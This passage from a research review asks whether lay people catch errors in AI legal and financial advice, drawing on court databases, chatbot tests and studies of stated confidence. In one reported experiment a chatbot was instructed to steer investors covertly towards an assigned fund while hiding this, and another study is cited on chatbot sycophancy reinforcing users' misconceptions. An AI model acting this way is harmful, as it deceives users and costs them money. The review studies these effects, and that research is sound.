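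Most of the people in these cases had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the 50 most recent rulings that Charlotin listed at the end of May, 30 (60%) involved people without lawyers and 20 involved lawyers.

An invented citation is probably the easiest legal error for a lay person to check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project. The user pastes in a citation, and the tool shows whether it can find the case. This takes no understanding of the law, and each invented case gives a litigant another chance to discover the problem. One person without a lawyer submitted a memorandum with six invented cases to Canada's Federal Court.

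When invented citations reach a judge, the litigant has usually failed to verify them, however much law they know. They may never have heard that chatbots invent cases, and so have no particular reason to look one up, especially when the citation has a plausible name, court and year.

The lawyers in the database are good evidence that legal knowledge is not enough to catch an AI's errors. They know what a citation is for and how to look one up, and they have a professional duty to check. Some of them were using AI tools sold to the legal profession, such as the lawyer in a 2026 appeal described by Vaquill, who had used CoCounsel. The 59% figure can't show that lay people are more careless than lawyers, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submits.

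A more important limitation here is that the database contains only cases where litigants failed to catch a fake citation, because a litigant who looks up a case, finds nothing and deletes it leaves no trace. Like Lee's British tracker, it also omits fakes that nobody caught. Litigants could be catching 20% or 95% of invented citations, and the database could still contain the same 2,334 rulings.

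Robert also reports that the number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. His explanation may not hold for people who use free chatbots. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found that free and low-cost models are probably not getting better at avoiding fabrications in legal work. If Charlotin is right, the fall is little evidence that users have become better at noticing errors, since fewer fabrications would reach the courts even if nobody checked more carefully.

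### More people without lawyers

Those 885 American entries are few compared with the number of people who now go to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. People representing themselves accounted for about 11% of cases for roughly two decades, but their share had reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. The growth came in areas where the main task is to write a well-organised account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints, consumer credit disputes and foreclosures. There was almost no growth in patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise.

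Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector over a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a case. The share with AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector wrongly flagged only one of about 800 complaints from before the AI period, so false alarms can't explain the rise. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the growth in self-representation, because everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, which left no comparison group.

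Few AI-assisted filings seem to end up in Charlotin's database. According to The Decoder, people representing themselves filed 41,490 federal cases in the 2025 fiscal year. If even a tenth of them used AI, that would be over 4,000 cases in one year in the federal courts alone, while the database has 885 rulings from all American courts in all years. Either most AI-assisted filings contain no invented material, perhaps because some users removed it, or much of it goes unmentioned, but the records don't show which.

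Court outcomes offer another way to look for bad advice that users failed to notice. *The New Pro Se*, an analysis of about 2.8 million federal filings, found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more authorities than others but were more likely to be dismissed, and at an earlier stage. There was no sign that they won more often. These filers may have followed wrong advice without realising it, but the results could have other causes. The AI-flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, who may have had weaker cases to begin with. Some people may also have known that their case was weak and filed it anyway because AI had made filing easier.

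American judges treat people without lawyers more gently. Since the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Haines v. Kerner*, courts have had to read their filings charitably, and they often overlook technical defects. Judges have mostly been lenient about invented citations too. Of the 30 people without lawyers in the 50 rulings from May, 14 received a warning or a reprimand, and Charlotin recorded no penalty for another eight. Only three had to pay, and the largest penalty was 1,000 US dollars. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) describes the same restraint in New York. At least 24 self-represented litigants in the US had received a financial penalty since the second half of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

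This leniency has limits. The law blog California Attorney's Fees reports that a California appeal court ruled in March 2026 that the ban on citing AI-invented authorities applies equally to people without lawyers. A Florida appeal court barred one litigant from filing anything more without a lawyer. In Britain, a father who represented himself had to pay £5,900 in costs, partly because he had relied on invented authorities that Charlotin lists.

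Charitable reading makes these records less reliable for studying what lay users notice. A judge who finds an invented case will probably mention it, but one who works out what a litigant meant by a muddled argument may not, and then neither the litigant nor a researcher learns that the AI's version was wrong. The records therefore overrepresent the errors that are easiest to prove. Even an explicit warning doesn't always prevent a repeat. The May rulings include the entry "Warning (again)" for a person suing the city of Rio Rancho, New Mexico.

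### Errors that a citation check misses

Looking up a citation shows only that the case exists. Hicks points out that an AI can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, which a user can discover only by reading the case carefully. An AI can also rely on a decision that a later court has overturned. Lawyers catch that with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each case, but the established citators require paid subscriptions. These errors are common among people without lawyers. In 15 of the 30 rulings against them in May, Charlotin recorded a misrepresented case or legal rule, usually alongside something invented.

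Many errors in legal advice involve no citation. For *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, Ryan and Hardie, two lawyers who supervise a free advice clinic at the Open University, put six everyday problems to four chatbots in 2023. They worded the questions as someone with no legal knowledge would, then asked, if necessary, whether any English law covered the problem. These chatbots are now very old, but their errors are useful because the lawyers spelled out what a correct answer needed.

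| Problem | What the lawyers expected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a marriage after a husband's affair | The no-fault divorce law in force since April 2022 | Bing and Bard brought in the previous law, from 1973 |
| Losing a job because of pregnancy | The three-month time limit, and the need to contact the conciliation service Acas first | ChatGPT 3.5, Bing and Bard mentioned neither |
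| A new washing machine that doesn't work | Remedies under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Bard suggested complaining to a "Consumer Protection Agency", which the UK doesn't have |
| A neighbour's loud party | The law of nuisance, which requires repeated incidents | GPT-4, Bing and Bard left out the need for repetition |

Lay readers are much more likely to notice some of these errors than others. Advice based on the wrong country's law often contains a clue. When Ryan and Hardie asked about the pregnant employee, Bing recommended an "attorney" and a "lawsuit", words that an English reader may recognise as American. A user who tried to find the address of the agency Bard invented would discover that it doesn't exist.

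The missing time limit gives the user no such clue. Suppose the woman who lost her job reads that her dismissal was probably unlawful, that she should gather evidence and that she might complain to her employer. All of this can be true, but nothing in it would prompt her to ask about a deadline, and she may spend four months following the advice and lose her right to claim. The Aldi worker's mistaken date at least appeared in his documents, where an official could point to it.

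An over-broad rule is nearly as hard to notice. An AI advisor might correctly tell a user kept awake by a party that English law treats excessive noise as a nuisance, but omit that one party is unlikely to be enough. To notice the omission, the user would have to suspect that the rule has conditions. Searching for "noise nuisance law" might well reassure them, because it would confirm that the law exists.

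GPT-4 did much better on the pregnancy question. It began with American law, but when the lawyers asked about England, it mentioned both the time limit and the Acas step, and they gave the answer full marks for accuracy. A user who didn't know to ask about England would not have seen that answer.

### Newer chatbots

Outdated law was still causing chatbot errors in early 2026. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots at that time on 60 disputes under Indian contract law, based on real cases with the names removed. The chatbots were right 80% to 100% of the time on the basic rules for forming a contract. Ten disputes concerned specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying compensation. A 2018 amendment made these orders much harder for judges to refuse. On these disputes, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity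 60% and Meta AI 50%.

John and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the many judgments from before the amendment. If so, a careful user who looked up the old rule would find many genuine cases supporting it, which would make the wrong answer look better. Meta AI rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. But each chatbot was instructed to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, so ordinary users may see more hedging.

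More capable models are also worse at choosing the right law than at arguing from it. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 28 models on legal issues from real Chinese judgments, without letting them search for sources. Out of 100, the models averaged 73 for whether their conclusions followed from the law and facts they had set out, and 67 for whether the law they cited addressed the issue. Lawyers who marked a sample of the answers found the same weakness. GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, scored 94 for its arguments and 86 for the relevance of the law it cited. Lay users can follow the steps of an argument but have little way of telling that it started from the wrong statute.

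This gap was much wider in an older test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that examiners for Poland's public procurement appeal board gave every model they tested zero for its use of legal provisions, but praised the style and language. The examiners did not test whether good style makes people miss errors.

We can't infer that AI legal advice is generally worse than a professional's. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), several models and a human expert each wrote an email advising a client on a consumer complaint, and the expert's email scored lowest. This was only one task and one expert, but it suggests that users who reject advice merely because it came from an AI would sometimes reject the better answer.

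### Facts the user leaves out

Some legal advice is wrong because the user's question leaves out important facts. *LexPilot* (2026) describes a small experiment with 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students. They read about real civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%, although their messages were nearly as long. With eight people in each group, the exact figures mean little, but the difference is plausible because people who don't know the law are less likely to know which facts matter legally.

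Errors caused by a fact the user left out may be the hardest for a lay user to notice. The AI's answer can be entirely correct for the situation the user described, cite real cases and mention every deadline. Checking the citations, asking a second chatbot the same question or reading the answer carefully would not reveal the error. Someone has to ask about the missing fact, such as whether the tenancy agreement was in writing or when the damage first appeared.

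A few people ask others to check the legal advice they get from AI. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 Reddit accounts from people who had used AI advice for a real legal problem, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. Some posters had compared several models, and some had asked a Reddit community to review the advice before they acted on it. The communities flagged errors and challenged overconfident advice. Far more accounts mentioned no checking.

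Owens and colleagues read this silence as a sign that people act on AI legal advice because it looks lawyerly and reassures them. That is possible, but someone telling a story on Reddit may leave out uninteresting details, such as a call to a helpline. Nearly all the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey had also consulted other sources, though they may not have used them to check what the chatbot told them.

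## Do lay users notice wrong financial advice?

Lay users often don't notice wrong financial advice, at least when the mistake is about fees and the chatbot argues for it well. In an experiment with two investment funds, about two-thirds of investors chose the worse fund when a chatbot recommended it, compared with just over a third of those who had no advice. Lay people are much better at spotting a crude investment fraud.

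Financial advice is hard to mark as right or wrong because several recommendations can be reasonable and luck affects the result. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test in which researchers asked seven chatbots the same questions about savings and investments. All seven recommended the same rate for withdrawing retirement savings, but they disagreed about how much to keep for emergencies. Three of them also suggested larger emergency funds for an imaginary person who was a woman or African American. The researchers did not think the advice was necessarily incorrect, so there was no clear error for a user to notice.

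### Two funds and one right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered investors two funds that tracked the same made-up stock index and differed only in their fees. Each fund took a fixed commission from every purchase and a percentage of the final value.

Suppose fund A charges 1 per purchase and 2% at the end, while fund B charges 2 per purchase and 1% at the end. If the market stays flat, each purchase leaves the investor with the following amounts.

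| Invested each period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 × 0.98 = 48.02 | 48 × 0.99 = 47.52 | A |
| 100 | 99 × 0.98 = 97.02 | 98 × 0.99 = 97.02 | Equal |
| 200 | 199 × 0.98 = 195.02 | 198 × 0.99 = 196.02 | B |

Every amount in the table rises or falls in proportion to the market, so someone who invests 50 each period gets about 1% more from fund A whatever the market does.

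In general, an investor who puts in x at a commission of β and a final fee of α receives (x − β)(1 − α), multiplied by a growth factor that is the same for both funds. Fund A is better when

x < [β_B(1 − α_B) − β_A(1 − α_A)] / (α_A − α_B)

With the fees above, this is (1.98 − 0.98) / 0.01, or 100.

This makes it unusually clear which fund is better. The researchers did not need to forecast the market, consult experts or know how much risk each investor was willing to take, because nobody could defend the worse fund as the cautious choice or as a gamble that might have paid off.

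The real experiment used larger fees. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. Fund A was therefore better for anyone investing 66 units or less per period. Investors received 100 units in each of six periods and decided how much to invest before they saw the exact fees, so the researchers knew which fund was better for each investor before any advice began.

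### What investors did with the advice

Greubel and colleagues ran the experiment online in April and May 2026. Their final sample was 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisors or banks. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and was given the fees and the amount each investor had chosen. The researchers randomly picked which fund the advisor would promote to each investor. They told the chatbot to steer people subtly towards that fund and never to reveal that it was doing so.

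Of the 300 investors who had no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so in the other groups.

| Source of advice | Investors | When the advisor promoted the better fund | When the advisor promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
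| Financial advisor on commission | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If the bad advice pushed nobody toward the better fund, it led nearly half of those who would have chosen correctly on their own to pick the worse one.

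If choosing the other fund counts as flagging the advice, investors with the neutral chatbot had a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, for a d′ of about 0.7. If investors without advice had each been assigned a random recommendation they never saw, their choices would have gone against 64% of the bad recommendations and 36% of the good ones, which also gives a d′ of 0.7. The chatbot therefore barely changed how well people could tell the funds apart, but it made them much more likely to choose whichever fund it recommended.

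Disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Investors told of this interest knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but they didn't know how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. The disclosure could therefore only make them warier in general. The experiment did not test a more specific warning, such as "the bank earns more if you choose fund A".

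Human advisors earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, but lay advisors still had clearly less influence than the chatbot. Financial advisors' influence was closer to the chatbot's, and the remaining difference is uncertain because that group had only 200 investors.

The bad advice was hard to recognise because each fund had a real advantage. For someone investing 100 units a period, B was the better fund, but a chatbot promoting A could truthfully say that A's commission was a third of B's. An investor had to do the arithmetic to see that the lower commission didn't make up for A's higher final fee. Most investors sent the chatbot only one message.

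Many people seem to have relied on a rule of thumb instead of doing the calculation. Without advice, 88% of those for whom B was better chose it, but so did 72% of those for whom it was worse, perhaps because B had the lower percentage fee. When the chatbot promoted A to people who should have chosen B, fewer than half still chose B. Some of those who chose A probably gave up a correct answer they could not have explained.

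The investors also had little money at stake. Under the experiment's rules, someone investing 100 units a period gained about 6 pence on average by choosing the better fund. People investing their own savings might do the calculation or ask someone else.

Investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, a small sign that they could sense the difference. Greubel and colleagues suggest that a firm could review its chatbot's advice when satisfaction is unusually low. But people who rejected the bad advice may have lowered the average, so the ratings do not show that those who followed it had any doubts.

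### Persuasion and honest mistakes

The chatbot in this experiment had instructions never to abandon its assigned fund. When asked neutrally which fund was better, the same model chose correctly in 99% of 1,000 tests. A chatbot that makes an unintended mistake might hedge, change its answer when the user rephrases the question, or correct itself when asked to work through the figures. The experiment probably overstates how often people would follow an unintended error of the same kind, although the instructions included no arguments or persuasion techniques.

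The same results show that a mostly reliable chatbot could be useful. If the neutral chatbot's influence stayed the same, it could recommend the worse fund to about 44% of investors before its users as a group did as badly as people with no advice. Ordinary chatbots often give sensible advice on broad questions. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that following this advice would move most survey respondents closer to standard recommendations, such as holding diversified share funds and keeping a savings buffer.

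People can also follow financial advice partway. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one much riskier than the other, and could revise their choice. Of the 81% who made changes, 95% moved towards the portfolio they had seen, and on average they went about halfway. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's final choices. Neither portfolio was wrong, but how much risk people took depended partly on which one they happened to see. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

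In *GPT has become financially literate* (Niszczota and Abbas, 2023), 184 Americans estimated how much someone must save each month to buy a $33,333 boat in four years. They then saw an answer of $637.50 from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and on average moved their estimates about 65% of the way towards it. The correct answer is about $635, so they were right to trust the advice. Because everyone saw the same nearly correct answer, the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted a bad one.

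### Advisors that gave worse guidance

Advice can also be wrong because it doesn't suit the person. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice this. The researchers recruited 64 people at a university and analysed results from 60. Each participant read a short story about an imaginary investor, such as a cautious person who wants steady dividends, and played that investor in a conversation with an AI advisor. They then discussed four stocks with the advisor and ranked the stocks. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited the investor.

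The study measured guidance quality by the rank correlation between a participant's ranking and the expert's, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. All the advisors used Llama-3.1 8B, a small, old model.

One group of 31 people compared an outgoing, cheerful advisor with a more careful and reserved one. The average correlation was 0.12 after talking to the outgoing advisor and 0.26 after the careful one. Participants still said they were more willing to use the outgoing advisor again (5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the careful one). The outgoing advisor tended to emphasize a stock's strengths and pass over serious drawbacks.

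This is weak evidence that people prefer worse advice. With four stocks and 31 people, even random rankings would typically give an average correlation about 0.1 above or below zero, so the difference in guidance could easily be due to chance. Of the questionnaire's seven measures, which included satisfaction, usefulness and trust in the advisor's competence, only willingness to use the advisor differed clearly. Emotional trust was also higher for the outgoing advisor among people whose preferences both advisors had understood reasonably well, but the published averages imply that this group had only 17 people.

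A separate group of 29 people compared an advisor that knew the investor's preferences with one that didn't. The average correlation was 0.31 with the first and 0.11 with the second, yet people rated the two almost the same. The only clear difference in the ratings was that people thought the better-informed advisor provided more of the financial knowledge they needed.

Sometimes the advisor got the investor's preferences wrong, partly because participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock". When it captured at most half of the preferences, the average correlation fell to −0.23, so people tended to favour the less suitable stocks. This group had only about eight people, and they were judging what suited an imaginary investor. People might more easily notice advice that doesn't fit their own lives.

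### Obvious frauds

People do better when the investment itself looks suspicious. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked 1,201 lay people to act as an investor's advisor. They endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, while seven AI models never did so in their first replies. The frauds included schemes that promised mathematically impossible returns.

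The lay advisors also endorsed ordinary low-risk investments, such as an index fund, 78% of the time. If declining to endorse an investment counts as flagging it, their d′ was about 1.9, much higher than for the choice between two funds. The AI models endorsed the same low-risk investments only 44% of the time, so part of their perfect record on fraud came from endorsing investments less often in general.

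Powdthavee's participants judged investments rather than AI advice about them, and more than three-quarters scored highly on a financial literacy scale. Still, the results suggest most people would object if a chatbot recommended a fund that promised huge returns without risk. An unsuitable fee or a slightly risky portfolio is much less obviously wrong.

### When the user is already mistaken

Many users already hold financial misconceptions, and a chatbot can help correct them. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked American workers to rate, from −100 to 100, their agreement with ten common misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts the market. Each participant then talked with a version of GPT-4o, whose instructions included reasoning from finance professors, about the misconception they believed most strongly.

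In the first study, of 239 people, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that participants had also discussed with a chatbot. Among those who returned ten days later, the change had lasted. On average, people ended up near zero on the scale, so many had become unsure rather than adopting the opposite view.

In the second study, of 721 people, the chatbot's effect depended heavily on its instructions. When the researchers told it to correct the misconception, belief fell by 49 points more than among people who did an unrelated task. When they told it only to discuss the misconception, it had no measurable effect on average. But 27.6% of that group became more convinced of their mistake, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task and about 20% of those who wrote down their reasons for the belief.

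GPT-4o may have encouraged some of these mistakes. Ross and colleagues asked the model about the misconceptions several times, and some of its answers endorsed them. Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that Eric So, one of the researchers, also blames chatbots' tendency to please their users. If a chatbot doesn't object to a mistaken belief, the user may take this as support for it.

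The 49-point effect may be an overestimate, because Ross and colleagues excluded people who went off topic only from the group whose chatbot tried to correct them. They kept 76% of that group and at least 95% of each other group. They also measured what people said they believed, not what people did with their money.

In these studies, participants moved towards the truth because the researchers had told the chatbot to argue for it. Greubel's investors moved towards the worse fund when their chatbot had the opposite instructions, so movement towards the truth does not show that people recognised the chatbot's arguments as sound.

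### Why markets teach slowly

People can't reliably judge financial advice by their returns, because good advice can lose money and bad advice can still be profitable. In each period of Greubel's experiment, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Fund B was the better choice for someone who invested 100 units in each of the six periods, or 600 in total. The two most extreme markets would have given these results.

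| Market | Final value in the better fund (B) | Final value in the worse fund (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in every period | 385 | 376 |
| Rises in every period | 1,512 | 1,479 |

Choosing the better fund added only about 2% to the final value, far less than the effect of the market, so an investor could lose more than a third of their money after taking good advice or more than double it after taking bad advice.

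There are 64 possible sequences of rises and falls. This investor would lose money in the same sequences whichever fund they chose, and those sequences have a combined probability of about 6.5%. They therefore could not tell from a gain or loss alone whether they had chosen the right fund. They would need to calculate what the other fund would have paid.

Advice about individual stocks is even harder to judge from results. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that AI recommendations under simple prompts were only slightly more accurate than chance. If an advisor's tips were right 52% of the time, an investor would need roughly 2,500 independent tips to be reasonably sure the advisor was better than a coin toss, which would take about 48 years at one tip a week.

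Some financial mistakes also take years to show. An extra half a percentage point in annual fees reduces the value of a one-time investment by about 14% over 30 years, but the loss is hardly visible in any one year. Currency's *AI financial advice* points out that a mistaken tax decision may not surface until an audit.

Other mistakes may never become visible. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* describes a hypothetical 63-year-old retiree. A chatbot advises her to immediately claim Social Security, the US state pension, perhaps without considering that her spouse is younger and in poor health. Her payments would arrive every month whether or not this was the best time to claim.

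People can judge some advice without waiting to see how the market performs. Greubel's investors knew both funds' fees before they chose, so they could have found the better fund by subtracting the commission from each payment and then taking off the final percentage.

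## Do fluent writing and a confident tone hide errors?

To some extent they do. Changing how sure an AI advisor sounds changes how much people believe it. Longer explanations also make an answer more believable without helping people tell whether it is right. Both findings come from experiments that varied the wording directly, so they are good evidence of cause and effect. The evidence is weaker for a warm or chatty manner. It is weaker still for fluency (how easily a text reads), because the best-known experiments on it did not involve AI.

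### Two shortcuts that often work

When a sentence is easy to read, people can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true somewhat more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were true. One explanation is that familiar claims are easier to take in and also more likely to be true than unfamiliar ones.

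It isn't clear how far the experiments with coloured print apply to a page of advice. Daniel Oppenheimer found in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) that readers thought less of writers who used needlessly long words. That would predict a lower opinion of ChatGPT's legal answers, which were harder to read than the lawyers', yet lay readers were slightly more willing to act on them. Chatbot text is fluent in another sense, in that it is grammatical, well organised and addressed to the question. This may impress readers more than short words do, but the coloured-print experiments can't show whether it does.

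The second shortcut is the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a surer advisor is better informed. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004) by showing people stock forecasts from two imaginary financial advisors. People tended to prefer the advisor who gave more extreme probabilities, even though the more moderate one was better calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities were closer to how often the forecasts came true. The heuristic is still sensible in ordinary life, because someone who knows the answer usually sounds surer than someone who is guessing.

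Human advisors also lose credibility when they are confident and wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in imaginary trials. People found confident witnesses more credible at first. But an error reduced a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken claim, and after an error a hesitant witness could seem more credible than a confident one. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people consider whether a source knows the limits of its own knowledge.

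This protects lay users only if they find out about the error. Tenney's participants learned of it from the researchers. Someone wrongly told that a headache is only eye strain will often recover anyway, since most headaches pass, and the advice will seem to have been right. With a credence good, the user may not discover the mistake even later. So confidence raises an advisor's credibility with lay users, as it did in Tenney's study, but they seldom learn of the errors that would lower it.

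### Why these cues say less about an AI advisor

How much a listener should trust a confident tone depends on how often the advisor sounds confident when wrong. Suppose a human advisor is right 80% of the time, and sounds sure in 80% of her right answers but 30% of her wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 64 are right and sound sure, while 6 are wrong and sound sure. Her confident answers are therefore right 91% of the time (64 of 70), and her unsure answers are right 53% of the time (16 of 30).

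Now suppose an AI advisor is also right 80% of the time but sounds sure in 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. A confident answer then has an 80% chance of being right, the same as if the user had ignored the tone. A user who has learned from people to trust confident answers more will overestimate that chance.

Good writing loses its value as evidence of expertise when a language model produces it. A person who can write a clear, orderly page about blood pressure drugs has probably studied them. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text how such pages are worded, and can produce one with the wrong dose in it. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* uses the word "epistemia" for the resulting confusion, in which readers treat plausible language as a substitute for truth. The article makes an argument about how people read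 and does not measure how often they are misled.

There is some direct evidence that an AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which researchers asked people and four language models how well they expected to do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting American football results. Both tended to be overconfident. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* reports that, unlike people, the models failed to adjust their confidence after performing poorly. Some models, including ChatGPT, came closer to human calibration than others.

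### What the model's probabilities imply and what readers believe

An AI advisor may sound equally sure of all its answers even when the model's internal calculations distinguish fairly well between good and bad ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), summarised the study as showing that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models.

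A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words or parts of words, which chatbot users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, scaled them to add up to one, and used the highest. For short-answer trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

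GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which came from a standard test set covering subjects from school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered the trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its normal explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the truth in two ways. Expected calibration error measures whether confidence is at the right level. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

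ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a reader gives 20 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 12 of them (60%) are. The reader gives another 20 answers a 50% chance, and 10 of them (50%) are right. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 0.15.

The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It doesn't depend on the general level of confidence. A reader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0.5, and a reader who rates every right answer above every wrong one scores 1.

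| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers of normal explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| AUC, model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, readers of normal explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.3, compared with about 1 for the models' own probabilities. The explanations therefore failed to convey most of the information in the probabilities.

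The AUC result is more persuasive than the calibration result. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so they included many that the models got wrong. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who reasonably expected roughly its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. Lowering every estimate by 20 points would correct that overconfidence but would not change the AUC.

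The explanations were also one-sided by design, because the researchers gave the model its chosen answer and asked it to explain that answer. They suspect that explanations are similarly one-sided in ordinary use, because once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow is text that supports it. They also suggest that training on human approval may favour convincing explanations, but the study did not test either idea.

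### Longer explanations

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations. Each answer first stated that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while answers without an explanation were about 9 words long.

Stated confidence strongly affected how much people believed answers from all three models. They believed answers that said "I am sure" the most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". They also rated answers with long explanations higher than those with short ones, and rated answers with no explanation lowest.

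In this study, long explanations didn't help readers tell whether an answer was right, so they weren't a good reason to give it more credit. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the data favoured no real difference. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the stated confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so readers who paid attention to it were often misled.

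Length may matter less when people are deciding what to do. In the South Korean pension experiment, adding a sentence or two of reasoning had no detectable effect, although that is a much smaller change than going from 9 words to 115.

### Matching the wording to the probabilities

If people respond to stated confidence, an AI advisor could help them by sounding sure only when its internal probability is high. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit from answers they had already collected, keeping a rating only if the wording the participant saw matched the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" up to a probability of 0.65, "somewhat sure" from there to 0.75, and "sure" above it.

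| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' calibration error, normal explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers' calibration error, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Readers' AUC, normal explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers' AUC, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

This is a large improvement for a change of a few words. For readers of GPT-3.5's answers, d′ rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7. The figures were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their normal explanations to sound more or less sure.

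The table probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, which is still better than with normal explanations. No one in the experiment used an advisor whose wording was consistently reliable. People who did might learn to pay more attention to expressions of doubt, or might stop reading opening phrases such as "I am somewhat sure" after seeing them many times.

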